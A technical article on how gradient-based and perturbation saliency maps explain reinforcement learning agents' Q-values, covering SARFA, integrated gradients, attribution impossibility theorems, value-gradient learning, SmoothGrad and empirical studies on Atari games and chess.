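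### Crop pests and Blackjack

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction for reinforcement learning with a farming example in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent decides how much to water a crop, given the humidity, the crop's weight and the solar radiation. They measure a feature's importance by changing it slightly. Their action-based measure divides the resulting change in the action by the size of the step, and their Q-based measure does the same with the change in the Q-value. Pests would reduce the harvest, and therefore the Q-value, without affecting how much water the crop should get.

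They did not simulate the pests, but they work through a one-step problem with the same structure. The state has two features, $S_1$ and $S_2$, and the action *a* is a number between −1 and 1. The reward is

$$R=100\,S_2+a\,S_1$$

The best action is 1 if $S_1$ is positive and −1 if it is negative. The task has only one step, so the Q-value equals the reward and its gradient is (*a*, 100). $S_2$ therefore appears 100 times as important as $S_1$, although the best action does not depend on it. The Q-value of action 1 minus that of action −1 is $2S_1$, which has gradient (2, 0).

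Both measures also account for how features affect each other. In the irrigation simulation, humidity affects the crop's weight, and the agent waters heavier crops more. A saliency map leaves out this indirect effect because it holds the crop's weight fixed, so Wang, Meng and colleagues found humidity to be more important than the map indicates.

They recommend the action-based measure by default, but it failed on a simplified version of Blackjack, where the player either draws a card or stops. Changing the total of the player's hand by one usually didn't change the decision, so the hand scored zero at most steps, even though a player needs to know it. The Q-based measure gave a more reasonable explanation. The difference in Q between drawing and stopping should avoid both failures, because it can change with the hand even when the decision doesn't, and anything that changes both Q-values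 equally cancels out.

### Explaining a preference

Computing the gradient of the gap between two Q-values takes no more work than computing the gradient of one. The software starts the backward pass with a 1 at the chosen action and a −1 at the alternative. The user has to pick the alternative, and a game with 18 actions offers 17. The runner-up may be an uninteresting near-duplicate of the chosen action, such as the same movement with the fire button pressed.

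*Explain Your Move* introduced SARFA, a method that compares the chosen action with all the others at once. SARFA removes or blurs one feature at a time instead of computing a gradient, so it also works on programs that have none, such as the chess engine Stockfish. In one position, Stockfish moves a bishop to b6, where it traps a rook and a queen. White's own queen plays no part in this, but removing it lowers the value of every move, so earlier perturbation methods, which track Q, V or the whole policy, highlight that queen.

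SARFA first applies softmax to the Q-values:

$$P(s,\hat a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}$$

A term shared by all actions multiplies the numerator and denominator of this fraction by the same factor, so it cancels. The *specificity* score Δp is the amount by which P falls when a feature is removed. For the car with the obstacle at 0.4, P(swerve) is 0.525. Emptying the tank does not change this, so Δp for fuel is zero. Moving the obstacle away to 1 reduces P(swerve) to 0.450, so Δp for the obstacle is 0.075.

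The second part of the score, *relevance*, handles features that matter to other moves. In the same chess position, removing a black pawn from c6 makes a different bishop move, to b4, more attractive. This lowers P for the chosen move although the chosen move is as good as ever. SARFA measures how much the relative values of the other moves have shifted, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It then combines the two parts:

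$$K=\frac{1}{1+D},\qquad S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

The score S is low if either part is low, so it leaves out the pawn. Whether it should leave out the pawn depends on the question. The pawn is a good answer to why the bishop went to b6 and not b4, and a score based on the difference in Q-value between those two moves would include it.

*Explain Your Move* tested the maps on forty chess players of club strength, each of whom saw fifteen puzzles:

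| Map shown with the puzzle | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Method of Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Method of Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

Players did worse with either of the older maps than with none, which suggests that highlighting pieces irrelevant to the move confuses people. But the test measures how well a map helps people find a good move, and a map could help by highlighting the right pieces even if it misrepresented how Stockfish found the move.

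SARFA also cannot show that an empty square matters, because there is nothing there to remove. Some removals create positions that the game could never reach. The softmax depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged but alters P, and with a gap as small as the Seaquest average, the best two actions get almost the same P. The gradient of a gap also scales with the rewards, but the ranking of the features stays the same.

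It is also possible to differentiate P directly, which gives

$$\nabla_s P(s,\hat a)=P(s,\hat a)\Big(\nabla_s Q(s,\hat a)-\sum_a P(s,a)\,\nabla_s Q(s,a)\Big)$$

For the car, this is about (−0.75, 0). With only two actions, it equals the gradient of the gap multiplied by a constant, here about 0.25.

### When the plain gradient is the right one

Someone who wants to understand a forecast should differentiate the Q-value. Suppose an operator uses the car's Q-value to judge how well the rest of the journey will go, and the fuel gauge sticks. The forecast will be wrong even though the car still steers correctly. Because the slope is 10, a fuel reading that is 0.1 too high inflates the forecast by 1.

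Features that don't matter to one decision can matter to an earlier one. If the car comes to a junction where one road passes a petrol station, its two options lead to states with different amounts of fuel, and the slope of V with respect to fuel helps determine which is better. Subtracting V removes only what all the actions have in common in the current state, so fuel can still influence how the agent drives even if its effect disappears there.

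### Flat regions

Taking the gradient of the gap between the Q-values removes the terms they share, but it doesn't help where their slopes are zero. With the tank still at 0.8 and the obstacle at 0.6, the Q-values are 8.0 for going straight and 7.8 for swerving, so the car goes straight. With the obstacle at 0.3, they are 7.2 and 7.6, so the car swerves. The distance to the obstacle determines the choice, yet at 0.6 the gradients of both Q-values and of the gap are zero for distance.

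Researchers call such flatness *saturation*, and ReLU units cause it whenever they are off. A greedy agent's chosen action is an extreme case because it stays constant until it switches. This is why the action-based measure gave so many zeros in Blackjack.

People who ask why an agent acted as it did often have such larger changes in mind. Gajcin and Dusparic define a counterfactual explanation as a change to the input, preferably as small as possible, that would make the model decide differently. For the car at 0.6, the obstacle would have to be closer than about 0.43. No gradient at 0.6 reveals this threshold, and a gradient-based search has no slope to follow there.

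### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated gradients average the slope along a line from a baseline to the actual state, so they can pick up a slope along the way even if the slope is zero at the actual state. With the obstacle at 0.6 and a baseline of 0.3, for example, the slope of Q(straight) with respect to distance is 4 for the first two thirds of the line and 0 for the last third, an average of 8/3. Multiplying this by the change in distance, 0.3, attributes 0.8 to distance, which is the amount Q(straight) rises between the two positions. For the gap, swerve minus straight, the method attributes −0.6 to distance and 0 to fuel, so it handles both saturation and shared terms.

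With a baseline of 1.0, however, the slope is zero along the whole line from 1.0 down to 0.6, so distance gets no credit for either Q-value. Both results are accurate, because an obstacle at 0.6 is better than one at 0.3 and no worse than one at 1.0. But it is hard to choose a baseline that reveals the slope without already knowing where the network is flat.

Software often uses zero as the default baseline, which makes the result depend on how the data is encoded. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that read handwritten digits and give identical outputs. One takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their raw gradients are identical, but their integrated gradients from a baseline of zero differ. The integrated gradients match when the baseline is a black image in both encodings. If the car's distance ran from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1,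 a baseline of zero would mean a distant obstacle instead of a collision, and the credit for distance at 0.6 on the original scale would drop from 2 to 0.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list other common baselines, including the average input, random training examples and a blurred copy of the image. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and that researchers should report the baseline along with the map.

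### What the impossibility theorems cover

Integrated gradients are *complete* and *linear*, which many researchers regard as advantages. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, also has both properties.

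Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that these properties come at a price. They imagine a user who sees only a feature's attribution and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model near the current input, for example that its output falls as the feature increases or that it rises. Specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the chance of correctly rejecting it when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. For every complete and linear method, and every way of interpreting its results,

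$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

A coin flip achieves exactly 1. The theorem requires a baseline at least partly outside the neighbourhood, and a class of models that includes simple piecewise linear functions, as reasonably large ReLU networks do.

In the car example, with a baseline of 0.3, the credit for distance at 0.6 depends only on the Q-values at those two positions. As long as those values are unchanged, the credit remains 0.8 whether the curve rises, falls or stays level around 0.6, so it contains no information about the slope there.

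The theorem is about the worst case, so trained networks might be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They tested whether explanation methods could tell if increasing a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients did much better than guessing on some of the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image tests varied single pixels, which is a harsh test for methods that people mostly use to find regions. None of the networks was a reinforcement learning agent.

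Plain gradients are not complete, so the main theorem does not apply to them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient can perfectly distinguish sensitive from insensitive features if the change in question is small enough. This leaves saturation untouched, since moving an obstacle from 0.6 to 0.3 is not a small change. (Sarpong and Commey describe the paper as proving that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is broader than what it proves.)

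A different theorem does apply to rankings by plain gradients. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. In Pong, where the ball and the opponent's paddle move together, one successful agent may rely mainly on the ball and another on the paddle. A faithful ranking must therefore differ between the two agents, so it describes a particular network rather than the game.

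Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on many altered inputs. For the car, this takes only eleven runs. With the obstacle at 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1, the car swerves at 0.4 or closer and goes straight at 0.5 or beyond. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. In one of their examples, with ten features, it takes about 20,000 runs to detect over 90% of sensitive models without false alarms. For a screen with thousands of pixels, a researcher has to choose a few changes worth testing, such as moving or removing a whole object.

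## Why accurate Q-values can have inaccurate gradients

Running the network on altered inputs shows how the network behaves, but a user may also want to know how reward actually depends on the state. The network's gradient shows this only if it matches the gradient of the true Q-function. Otherwise, it still describes the network accurately but is a poor guide to the task.

### The Bellman equation for gradients

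Suppose the next state is a smooth function of the current state and action, $s'=f(s,a)$, with no randomness. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation becomes

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma V\big(f(s,a)\big)$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to *s* gives

$$\nabla_s Q(s,a)=\nabla_s r(s,a)+\gamma\,J^{\top}\,\nabla V(s')$$

Here *J* is the matrix of derivatives $\partial f_i/\partial s_j$, which describes how each feature of the next state changes with each feature of the current one. The Q-value can therefore have a slope with respect to a feature because the feature changes the immediate reward, or because it changes the next state and, through it, that state's value. Fuel gives a real car no reward by itself, so the entire slope with respect to fuel would come from the second term.

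The formula holds under these conditions:

- The reward and the dynamics have derivatives with respect to the state. A collision breaks this, because a tiny change in position can decide whether it happens.
- V has a slope at the next state. It may not have one where the agent switches from one action to another.
- The effect of a small change doesn't grow faster over time than discounting shrinks it.
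- If the dynamics are random, the slope of the average return equals the average of the slopes.

The third condition can fail even when everything else is smooth. Let the reward be sin(*s*), let the state double at every step whatever the agent does, and let γ be 0.9. Then

$$V(s)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}0.9^t\sin(2^t s)$$

This sum never exceeds 10. But differentiating multiplies each term by $2^t$, so the terms grow like $1.8^t$ and the sum of slopes does not converge. V is a version of Weierstrass's function, which is continuous but has no finite slope anywhere. A network could fit V arbitrarily closely, but V would still have no gradient for the network's gradient to match.

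Debes and Tuytelaars need a similar condition when they train slopes. Their method provably converges if γκ is below 1, where κ grows with the sensitivity of the environment and the policy. They point out that if the physics of a task produces large slopes, the only remedy is to lower γ, which makes the agent more short-sighted.

### Holding the first action fixed

A simple case shows what the formula measures. An agent stands at position *s* on a line and moves by *a*, so $s'=s+a$. The reward is $-s^2$, γ is 0.9, and the policy is $a=-0.5s$, which halves the distance to zero at each step. The rewards form a geometric series:

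$$V(s)=-s^2\big(1+0.225+0.225^2+\dots\big)=-\frac{s^2}{0.775}\approx-1.290\,s^2$$

$$Q(s,a)=-s^2+0.9\,V(s+a)\approx-s^2-1.161\,(s+a)^2$$

At *s* = 1 the policy chooses *a* = −0.5, and Q and V are both −1.290, but their slopes differ. The slope of V is −2.581. The slope of Q is −3.161, which is the sum of −2 from the immediate reward and 0.9 × (−1.290) = −1.161 from the next state.

The difference comes from the first action. Suppose the agent starts at 1.1 instead of 1. Q holds the first move at −0.5, so the agent lands at 0.6. V lets the agent respond with a move of −0.55, so it lands at 0.55, which is better. In general,

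$$\nabla V(s)=\nabla_s Q(s,a)+\Big(\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial s}\Big)^{\top}\nabla_a Q(s,a),\qquad a=\pi(s)$$

and here the extra term is (−0.5) × (−1.161) = 0.581. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026), a paper on training language models with reinforcement learning, differentiates in the second way, counting both the direct effect of the state and its indirect effect through the action.

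So even accurate gradients of Q and V can differ. The gradient of Q applies if the agent has committed to its action before the state changes, and the gradient of V applies if the agent will see the change and react.

The two slopes are equal when the agent chooses the best action from a continuous range and that action is not at either end of the range. *Reinforcement Learning by Value-Gradients* (Fairbank, 2008) notes that Q is then flat with respect to the action. In this example, moving carries no penalty, so the best policy would jump straight to zero, and both slopes would be −2. The slopes also match for a greedy agent with a short list of actions, except at states where it switches actions, because elsewhere a tiny change in the state does not change its choice.

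### Small errors in value, large errors in slope

Now suppose that the true Q-value has a slope of 2 and that the network's estimate is wrong by

$$0.01\,\sin(1000\,s)$$

The error never exceeds 0.01, and the mean squared error is 0.00005, which would count as an excellent fit. But the derivative of the error is 10 cos(1000*s*), so the network's slope ranges from 12 at *s* = 0 to −8 at *s* = 0.00314. Conversely, adding 5 to every Q-value would make the fit poor without changing any slope.

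Training usually relies on smoothness to rule out such ripples. If the error is at most ε everywhere on the line, and the error's second derivative is at most *M* in magnitude, a classical inequality limits the error in the slope to $\sqrt{2\varepsilon M}$. With ε = 0.01 and *M* = 10, the slope is off by at most 0.45. For the ripple, *M* is 10,000 and the bound is about 14, which is too large to be useful. A ReLU network's slope jumps at every kink, so there may be no finite *M* for its error.

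An agent's value estimates can be exactly right in every state it visits while their slopes are wrong. In an example from Fairbank, an agent moves along a line, receives a penalty for each move, and receives a final penalty equal to the square of its distance from zero. Its value function is −8 everywhere. If the agent starts at about 2.83, it stays put, because all positions have the same estimated value and moving is penalized. Its final penalty is then 8, exactly as predicted, so the training error is zero and learning stops. The estimated slope is also zero, but the true slope at 2.83 for an agent that stays put is about −5.7.

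Random exploration helps because it takes the agent to neighbouring positions, where the prediction of −8 is wrong. For a one-step version of the task, Fairbank calculated that once the overall level of the values is right, ordinary training corrects the slope at a speed proportional to the square of the typical size of the random moves. His trials fit this. Reducing their typical size from 1 to 0.1 raised the average number of updates from 1,716 to 172,445, and with no random moves every trial failed. A DQN explores by occasionally choosing a random action, so the exact formula doesn't apply, but it too can only learn about slopes from differences between states it has visited.

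### Training the slopes directly

Fairbank's alternative, *value-gradient learning*, uses the differentiated Bellman equation as the training target. The program runs a whole episode, works backwards from the end to compute what the slope of V should have been at each step, and adjusts the weights to match. In the one-step task, this took 1,728 updates with no exploration. In a two-step version, it took 1,597 updates, compared with 135,588 for ordinary training.

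These are toy problems, and the method assumes a known, deterministic, differentiable model of the environment. It can also diverge. Fairbank looked for cases where six learning algorithms diverge, two ordinary and four based on slopes, and found them for five. He proved that the sixth converges by showing that it is equivalent to improving the policy directly.

*Differential TD Learning for Value Function Approximation* (Devraj and Meyn, 2018) introduced differential temporal difference learning, which allows random dynamics. *Differential Temporal Difference Learning* (Devraj, Kontoyiannis and Meyn, 2020) extended the theory. The method estimates the value of a fixed policy as a weighted sum of chosen functions rather than with a neural network. The proofs assume that the system settles into a stable long-run pattern, that its randomness does not depend on the starting state, that the dynamics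 have bounded derivatives, and that the effects of a small change in the starting state die out fast enough.

One of their tests shows why slopes can be easier to learn than values. At each step, the state shrinks to 0.7 of its size and receives some random noise, and the agent pays a cost of $s^2$. The total discounted cost is

$$16.1+1.79\,s^2\ \ (\gamma=0.9)\qquad\text{or}\qquad 192.27+1.94\,s^2\ \ (\gamma=0.99)$$

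Raising γ makes the constant twelve times larger but barely changes the part that depends on the state. Ordinary training must estimate that part from noisy totals that consist mostly of the constant, whereas differentiating removes the constant. At γ = 0.9, ordinary estimates of the second coefficient had about ten times the variance of the differential ones, and Devraj and colleagues found a wider gap at 0.99. The differential method requires knowing the derivative of the dynamics, which they call perhaps its biggest drawback, and they leave the gradient of the Q-value to future work.

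Gradient errors matter in robotics because many actors learn by following the gradient of the critic's Q-value with respect to the action. *How to Learn a Useful Critic?* (2020) argues that minimising the usual training error does not guarantee a useful critic, and proposes minimising the error in this gradient instead. *Robust Control with Gradient Uncertainty* warns that an actor might exploit large gradients that exist only in the critic, which would make learning unstable.

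*Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies* (Balduzzi and Ghifary, 2015) avoids differentiating the critic. It adds small random noise to the critic's input and trains a separate network to predict how the value changes with the noise, which amounts to fitting a straight line around each point. The method was tested on data from robot arms with seven joints. The program had to produce seven torques, and the reward measured only their distance from the correct torques, not the direction of the error. To do well, the program had to work out that direction, which is the gradient. It was competitive with methods that were given the correct torques.

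Training slopes does not always improve performance. On six simulated robot tasks without added noise, the method of Debes and Tuytelaars only matched critics trained in the ordinary way. It beat all its competitors on three of the six tasks with noisy observations, and on three of the six with noisy dynamics. An older method that ignores randomness in the slopes did much worse on two of the tasks with noisy observations.

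These robot studies all examine gradients with respect to the action, and they measure success mainly by reward. None of this work compares an ordinary Q-network's gradient with respect to the *state* against the true one, so it shows that large errors are possible but not how common they are. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) nevertheless uses the critic's state gradient in place of the true one and trains the actor's memory to reproduce it.

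### Directions that never occur in play

Exploration can only reveal slopes in directions that the environment allows. Imagine a game in which two pixels always have the same brightness, because the same object covers both. Consider two networks:

$$Q_1=3x_1+3x_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad Q_2=100x_1-94x_2$$

On every screen the game can produce, $x_1=x_2$ and both networks output $6x_1$, so no amount of training data from the game can distinguish them. Yet their gradients are (3, 3) and (100, −94), and only the second suggests that brightening the second pixel is bad. The data show that the two slopes must sum to 6, but not how that sum is divided between the pixels.

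In a real game this is true of nearly every pixel, because moving objects change many pixels together. A DQN's input also includes the three previous frames, and a ball's current position limits where it can have been in them. The screens that occur in play form a low-dimensional surface in the space of all possible images. The training data constrains how Q changes along this surface, but changing a single pixel almost always leads off it, to an input the network was never trained on.

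A Q-value can have a large derivative with respect to a pixel that is always black (zero), although that pixel has never carried any information. In a fully connected first layer, ordinary training changes each weight in proportion to its input, so the weights from that pixel keep their random starting values. The effect is smaller in a DQN, which reuses the same image filters across the whole screen, so they are still trained on the places where something happens.

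For such pixels, it isn't clear what a correct slope would be. The true Q-value is the return that follows from a state of the game, so if the game cannot produce a screen with half a ball on it, there is no return to measure from that screen.

Combining the slopes still gives a clear answer for a change that does occur, such as the car moving and burning fuel. If the two pixels brighten together, the combined slope is 6 in both networks above. Greydanus and colleagues suspect that their perturbation maps are easier to read for a similar reason, because blurring keeps the change local and visually meaningful. But the game never shows a blurred ball either, and experiments that alter the game itself avoid that problem.

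Explanations can also be altered on purpose, which Sarpong and Commey list among the known ways in which attribution methods fail.

### Shattered gradients

The ripple in the earlier example was invented, but deep networks can produce something like it. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) examined ReLU networks with a single input, 200 units per layer and random weights, computing the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from each input to the next, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise, and the gradient at one input carried almost no information about the gradient at its neighbour.

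The reason lies in the paths from input to output. A path contributes to the gradient only if every ReLU along it is on. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input switches on half the units in a layer, and that a pair of inputs has a quarter of the units on in common. Half of the units that are on for one input are then also on for the other, so the share of common paths halves with every layer. The correlation between the two gradients is

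$$\frac{1}{2^L}$$

for a network with *L* layers. At 24 layers this is about one in 17 million. *Residual networks*, which have connections that skip layers, do much better. With the usual normalisation, the correlation falls roughly with the square root of the depth.

The result is less worrying for Q-networks than it sounds. The 2013 DQN of Mnih and colleagues has only three ReLU layers, for which the formula gives 1/8, and their larger 2015 version has four, which gives 1/16. The proof also covers only untrained, fully connected networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce shattering.

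There is some evidence that gradients fluctuate in trained networks, though it comes from an image classifier. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) gradually changed a photograph by an amount too small for a person to notice. The network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives for the pixel they tracked changed considerably. They suggest that these essentially meaningless fluctuations may explain why gradient maps look noisy. They also mention the possibility that the scattered pixels highlighted in the maps really are central to the network's decision.

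### SmoothGrad

Their remedy is SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. With *n* copies, the smoothed gradient of a Q-value is

$$\hat g(s)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_s Q(s+\epsilon_i,\,a),\qquad \epsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range gave the clearest maps, and that using more than 50 noisy copies made little difference. In a random sample of 200 images, the maps were consistently more coherent than plain gradients or integrated gradients. They judged this by eye, since they had no correct map for comparison. They also leave open whether the method works for the reason they propose, because noise may affect different textures differently.

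Averaging the slope over added noise works very well on the invented ripple if the noise is large enough. Noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the ripple's contribution to the slope by $e^{-(1000\sigma)^2/2}$. With σ = 0.01, almost none of that contribution remains, and the average slope is 2, the correct value. With σ = 0.001, the average slope still varies between about −4 and 8. Any absolute values have to be taken after averaging. Taking them first and averaging over many ripples gives about 6.5 instead of 2.

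SmoothGrad describes a blurred version of the network rather than the network at the exact input, because the average of many gradients is the gradient of an averaged function. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, accordingly calls it slightly less precise as a local explanation. In the car example, the slope of Q(straight) with respect to distance is 0 when the obstacle is at 0.6. With noise of 0.1 in the distance, about 16% of the copies have the obstacle closer than 0.5, where the slope is 4, so SmoothGrad gives 0.63. With noise of 0.2 it gives 1.23. This can usefully reveal an effect that saturation hides, but the user has to know how wide the neighbourhood was. At 0.4, where the plain gradient is correctly 4, noise of 0.1 lowers the result to 3.37.

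Averaging doesn't help in directions where play doesn't determine the slope. The slopes of $Q_2$ are 100 and −94 everywhere, so averaging leaves them unchanged. The noise may even make matters worse, because screens full of random speckles never occur in a game. Unless one clips the values, half of the noisy copies also give a black pixel a brightness below zero, the lowest possible value. *AdaptGrad* (2024) finds that samples outside the valid range add noise to SmoothGrad's maps, and adjusts the sampling to reduce it.

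### Features that come in steps

Some features have no values in between. A player in an adventure game either holds a key or doesn't, so let *k* be 1 or 0. Suppose the Q-value of walking to the door is 9 with the key and 5 without it. Both of these networks are exactly right:

$$Q=5+4k\qquad\text{and}\qquad Q=5+4k^3$$

The slope is 4 in the first network whether or not the player holds the key, but in the second it is 12 with the key and 0 without it. The slope measures how the Q-value would change if the player held slightly more or less of a key. That never happens, so training does not constrain the slope.

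The difference Q(*k* = 1) − Q(*k* = 0) is 4 for both networks, and computing it takes only one extra run of the network. However, the altered state must be possible. Taking the key away from a player standing behind the locked door may create a state that cannot occur in the game.

Replacing slopes with differences can work in training too. Devraj and colleagues applied their method to a queue of jobs whose length could only be a multiple of 1/24, and replaced each derivative with the change over one such step. Their theory does not cover this case, but the estimates varied far less than those of the ordinary methods. They list the reason as an open question.

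## What people see in gradient maps of trained agents

Theory shows that a Q-network's gradients can be badly wrong, but not how often this happens in trained agents. Most researchers who published gradient maps did not measure this either. They laid the map over the game screen, noted which parts it highlighted, and used those parts to explain the agent's play.

### Cars on the horizon

Wang and colleagues printed maps for two moments of Enduro, with the game in blue and green and the gradient in red. Each moment has one map for the value stream of their dueling network and one for the advantage stream. At the first moment, the value map marks the score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. No car is close ahead, and the advantage map shows little. At the second moment, a car is immediately in front, and the advantage map marks it.

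Wang and colleagues conclude that the value stream has learned to respond to the road, while the advantage stream responds only when a collision is close. This makes sense in Enduro, because a car on the horizon will affect the reward later, and steering hardly matters on an empty road. But they designed the two streams to behave this way, so anyone who knows the game and the design would expect these pictures. The pictures also show only two moments, and it would be easy to pick two that fit. Counting how often the pattern holds over thousands of frames would be more convincing.

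The faint advantage map is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the advantage stream can change without affecting the Q-values. Another network that drives identically could have a bright advantage map on an empty road.

### Score displays

The score may appear in the value map because its digits help to predict reward, even though they have no effect on the cars. In Enduro the player has to overtake a set number of cars each day, and Yang and colleagues noted in a 2018 paper that an agent that reaches the target earns nothing more until the next day starts. When the counter has almost run out, the rewards are therefore about to stop.

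Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, also found gradients on the score digits in maps of DQN agents from several games. They were trying to explain why the best Breakout agents of the time stopped at around 450 points, when the game has two screens of bricks worth 448 points each. The second screen differs from the first only in the score, so they suspected that the networks relied too heavily on the score digits and failed when those digits changed. They took the maps as support for this explanation and suggested training an agent without the score pixels as a further check.

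That check matters because a gradient on the score digits can't show whether the network uses the score well or badly. Even a network that played both screens perfectly would need the score, because a nearly cleared wall is worth more on the first screen, where another full wall is still to come, than on the second.

*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in Gopher, a game in which a farmer protects carrots. The agent earned 0.8 for hitting the gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole, and its network estimated a separate Q-value for each kind of reward. The researchers added outputs that predicted the immediate rewards. They then computed Grad-CAM maps, which use gradients at a layer inside the network, for a state in which the agent had just filled a hole. The map for the hole-filling Q-value highlighted the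 scoreboard. The map for the predicted hole-filling reward highlighted the farmer's body and the ground at the far left, which are more relevant, though not precise.

Lu and colleagues call the scoreboard map a causal fallacy, because earning points changes the score and not the other way round. They argue that a Q-value may distort the causal structure because it compresses a long future into one number, whereas a predicted reward concerns only the next step.

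The scoreboard does not cause reward, but a map that highlights it may still describe the network accurately. If the network uses the score to estimate how much reward is still to come, a faithful map has to mark it. Compression over time would be easy to test as an explanation, because a Q-value with γ = 0 is the expected immediate reward. If compression is responsible, the scoreboard should fade from the maps as agents are trained with smaller values of γ.

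### Reading a diver's pixels

In Seaquest, the player's submarine shoots enemies and picks up divers. Zahavy and colleagues show three gradient maps of states with a diver on the screen. One marks both the diver and an enemy, and another leaves the diver unmarked. The third marks the diver as the agent shoots at it, and they write in the caption that the agent "misunderstood" the diver as an enemy.

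The map shows that the network's output is sensitive to the pixels where the diver is, but not whether the network treats those pixels as a diver, an enemy or something else. Zahavy and colleagues had better evidence elsewhere in the same paper. They recorded the network's value estimates for 120,000 game states and found them no higher when a diver was available or already on board. The agent also never collected more than two divers. The game awards points for rescues only after the player has brought six divers to the surface, and DQN training shrinks this bonus by counting every gain in score as +1. So the agent quite plausibly had not learned what divers are worth, but no saliency map is needed to conclude this.

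### Noisy gradients and the case for blurring

Greydanus and colleagues developed their blurring method because they found gradient maps generally poor. They illustrate this with maps of an actor-critic agent, where the maps made by blurring are much easier to read than the gradient maps. They explain the difference by arguing that a blur has a physical meaning, unlike many of the changes a gradient covers, but they do not test this explanation separately.

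A simpler possible reason is that each blur covers a patch several pixels wide, and the software computes a score only at every fifth pixel and interpolates the rest, which makes the map smooth by construction. A gradient map averaged over similar patches would also look smoother, without becoming any more or less accurate. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (2019) agrees that the blur produces clearer images than gradients do, which is again a judgement about appearance, and adds that the method requires a lot of computation.

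A readable map still needs interpreting. The Pong agent that Greydanus and colleagues trained won over 95% of the time against the game's built-in opponent, often with a shot the opponent could not return. From watching it play, they had assumed that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But just before the shot, the perturbation map marked little except the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves that works because the opponent is completely predictable.

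That may be true, but this agent has a memory, and the method blurs only the current frame. If the network has already computed the ball's path from earlier frames, blurring the ball now will change little, even though the agent depends on it.

The maps made by Greydanus and colleagues were more useful for finding out why some agents played badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps of several partly trained agents marked the corridors but not the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the rewards, and they found that the agent received zero reward when a ghost caught it. Anyone can confirm this without relying on the maps.

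### Thirty-one students and a planted cue

Greydanus and colleagues also tested whether their maps help people who are not experts. They used one agent that relied on the "hint pixels", which gave away an expert's likely move, and one control agent. The 31 students, all from Oregon State University, watched videos of both agents playing Breakout, first without maps and then with them. Each time, they answered which agent had the more robust strategy:

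| What the students saw | Control agent | Agent that used the hints | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 35.5% | 48.4% | 16.1% |
| Video with perturbation maps | 58.1% | 25.8% | 16.1% |

The number of students who answered correctly rose from 11 to 18. Students also answered a question about what each agent mainly used to make its decisions. Without maps, 67.7% thought that the agent with the hints used the ball, and with maps, the same percentage named the hint pixels. Many students said they changed their minds because this agent attended mainly to "the green dots".

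So the maps helped people notice a serious flaw that they could not see in the agent's play. But every student saw the plain videos first, and no comparison group watched them twice without maps, so a second viewing may account for part of the change. Eight students still chose the wrong agent at the end. The flaw was also unusually easy to spot, since the dots sat at the edge of the screen and had nothing to do with Breakout. In the chess study that tested SARFA, this kind of map made irrelevant pieces look as important as relevant ones, and players solved fewer puzzles with it than with no map.

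None of the students saw a gradient map, so the study can't show whether gradients would have revealed the hints. They might well have, because an agent that copies its moves from a few pixels should have large gradients at those pixels, unless its outputs are saturated.

### Six methods on Breakout and Seaquest

Rosynski and colleagues compared six methods by eye on Q-learning and actor-critic agents: the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, and three combinations of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, two of which they invented. They called a method stable if its highlights appeared in most frames of a video rather than only every fourth or fifth.

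The plain gradient did badly for every type of agent. Its maps mixed important objects with a lot of noise, and Rosynski and colleagues consider it very poorly suited to debugging. Guided backpropagation gave the most stable maps and marked most of the objects in both games. Grad-CAM did better on poorly trained agents but missed the divers on board and the oxygen bar in Seaquest. It also sometimes highlighted the background instead of the objects.

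The plain maps still showed some useful information. In Breakout, the Q-network's map marked the area where the ball breaks through the last row of bricks and starts to earn many points. In Seaquest, the oxygen bar stood out somewhat in the map of the value stream. Rosynski and colleagues saved one Q-learning agent after 325 of its 5,300 training games, when most of its moves were still random, and found little difference between its plain and guided maps.

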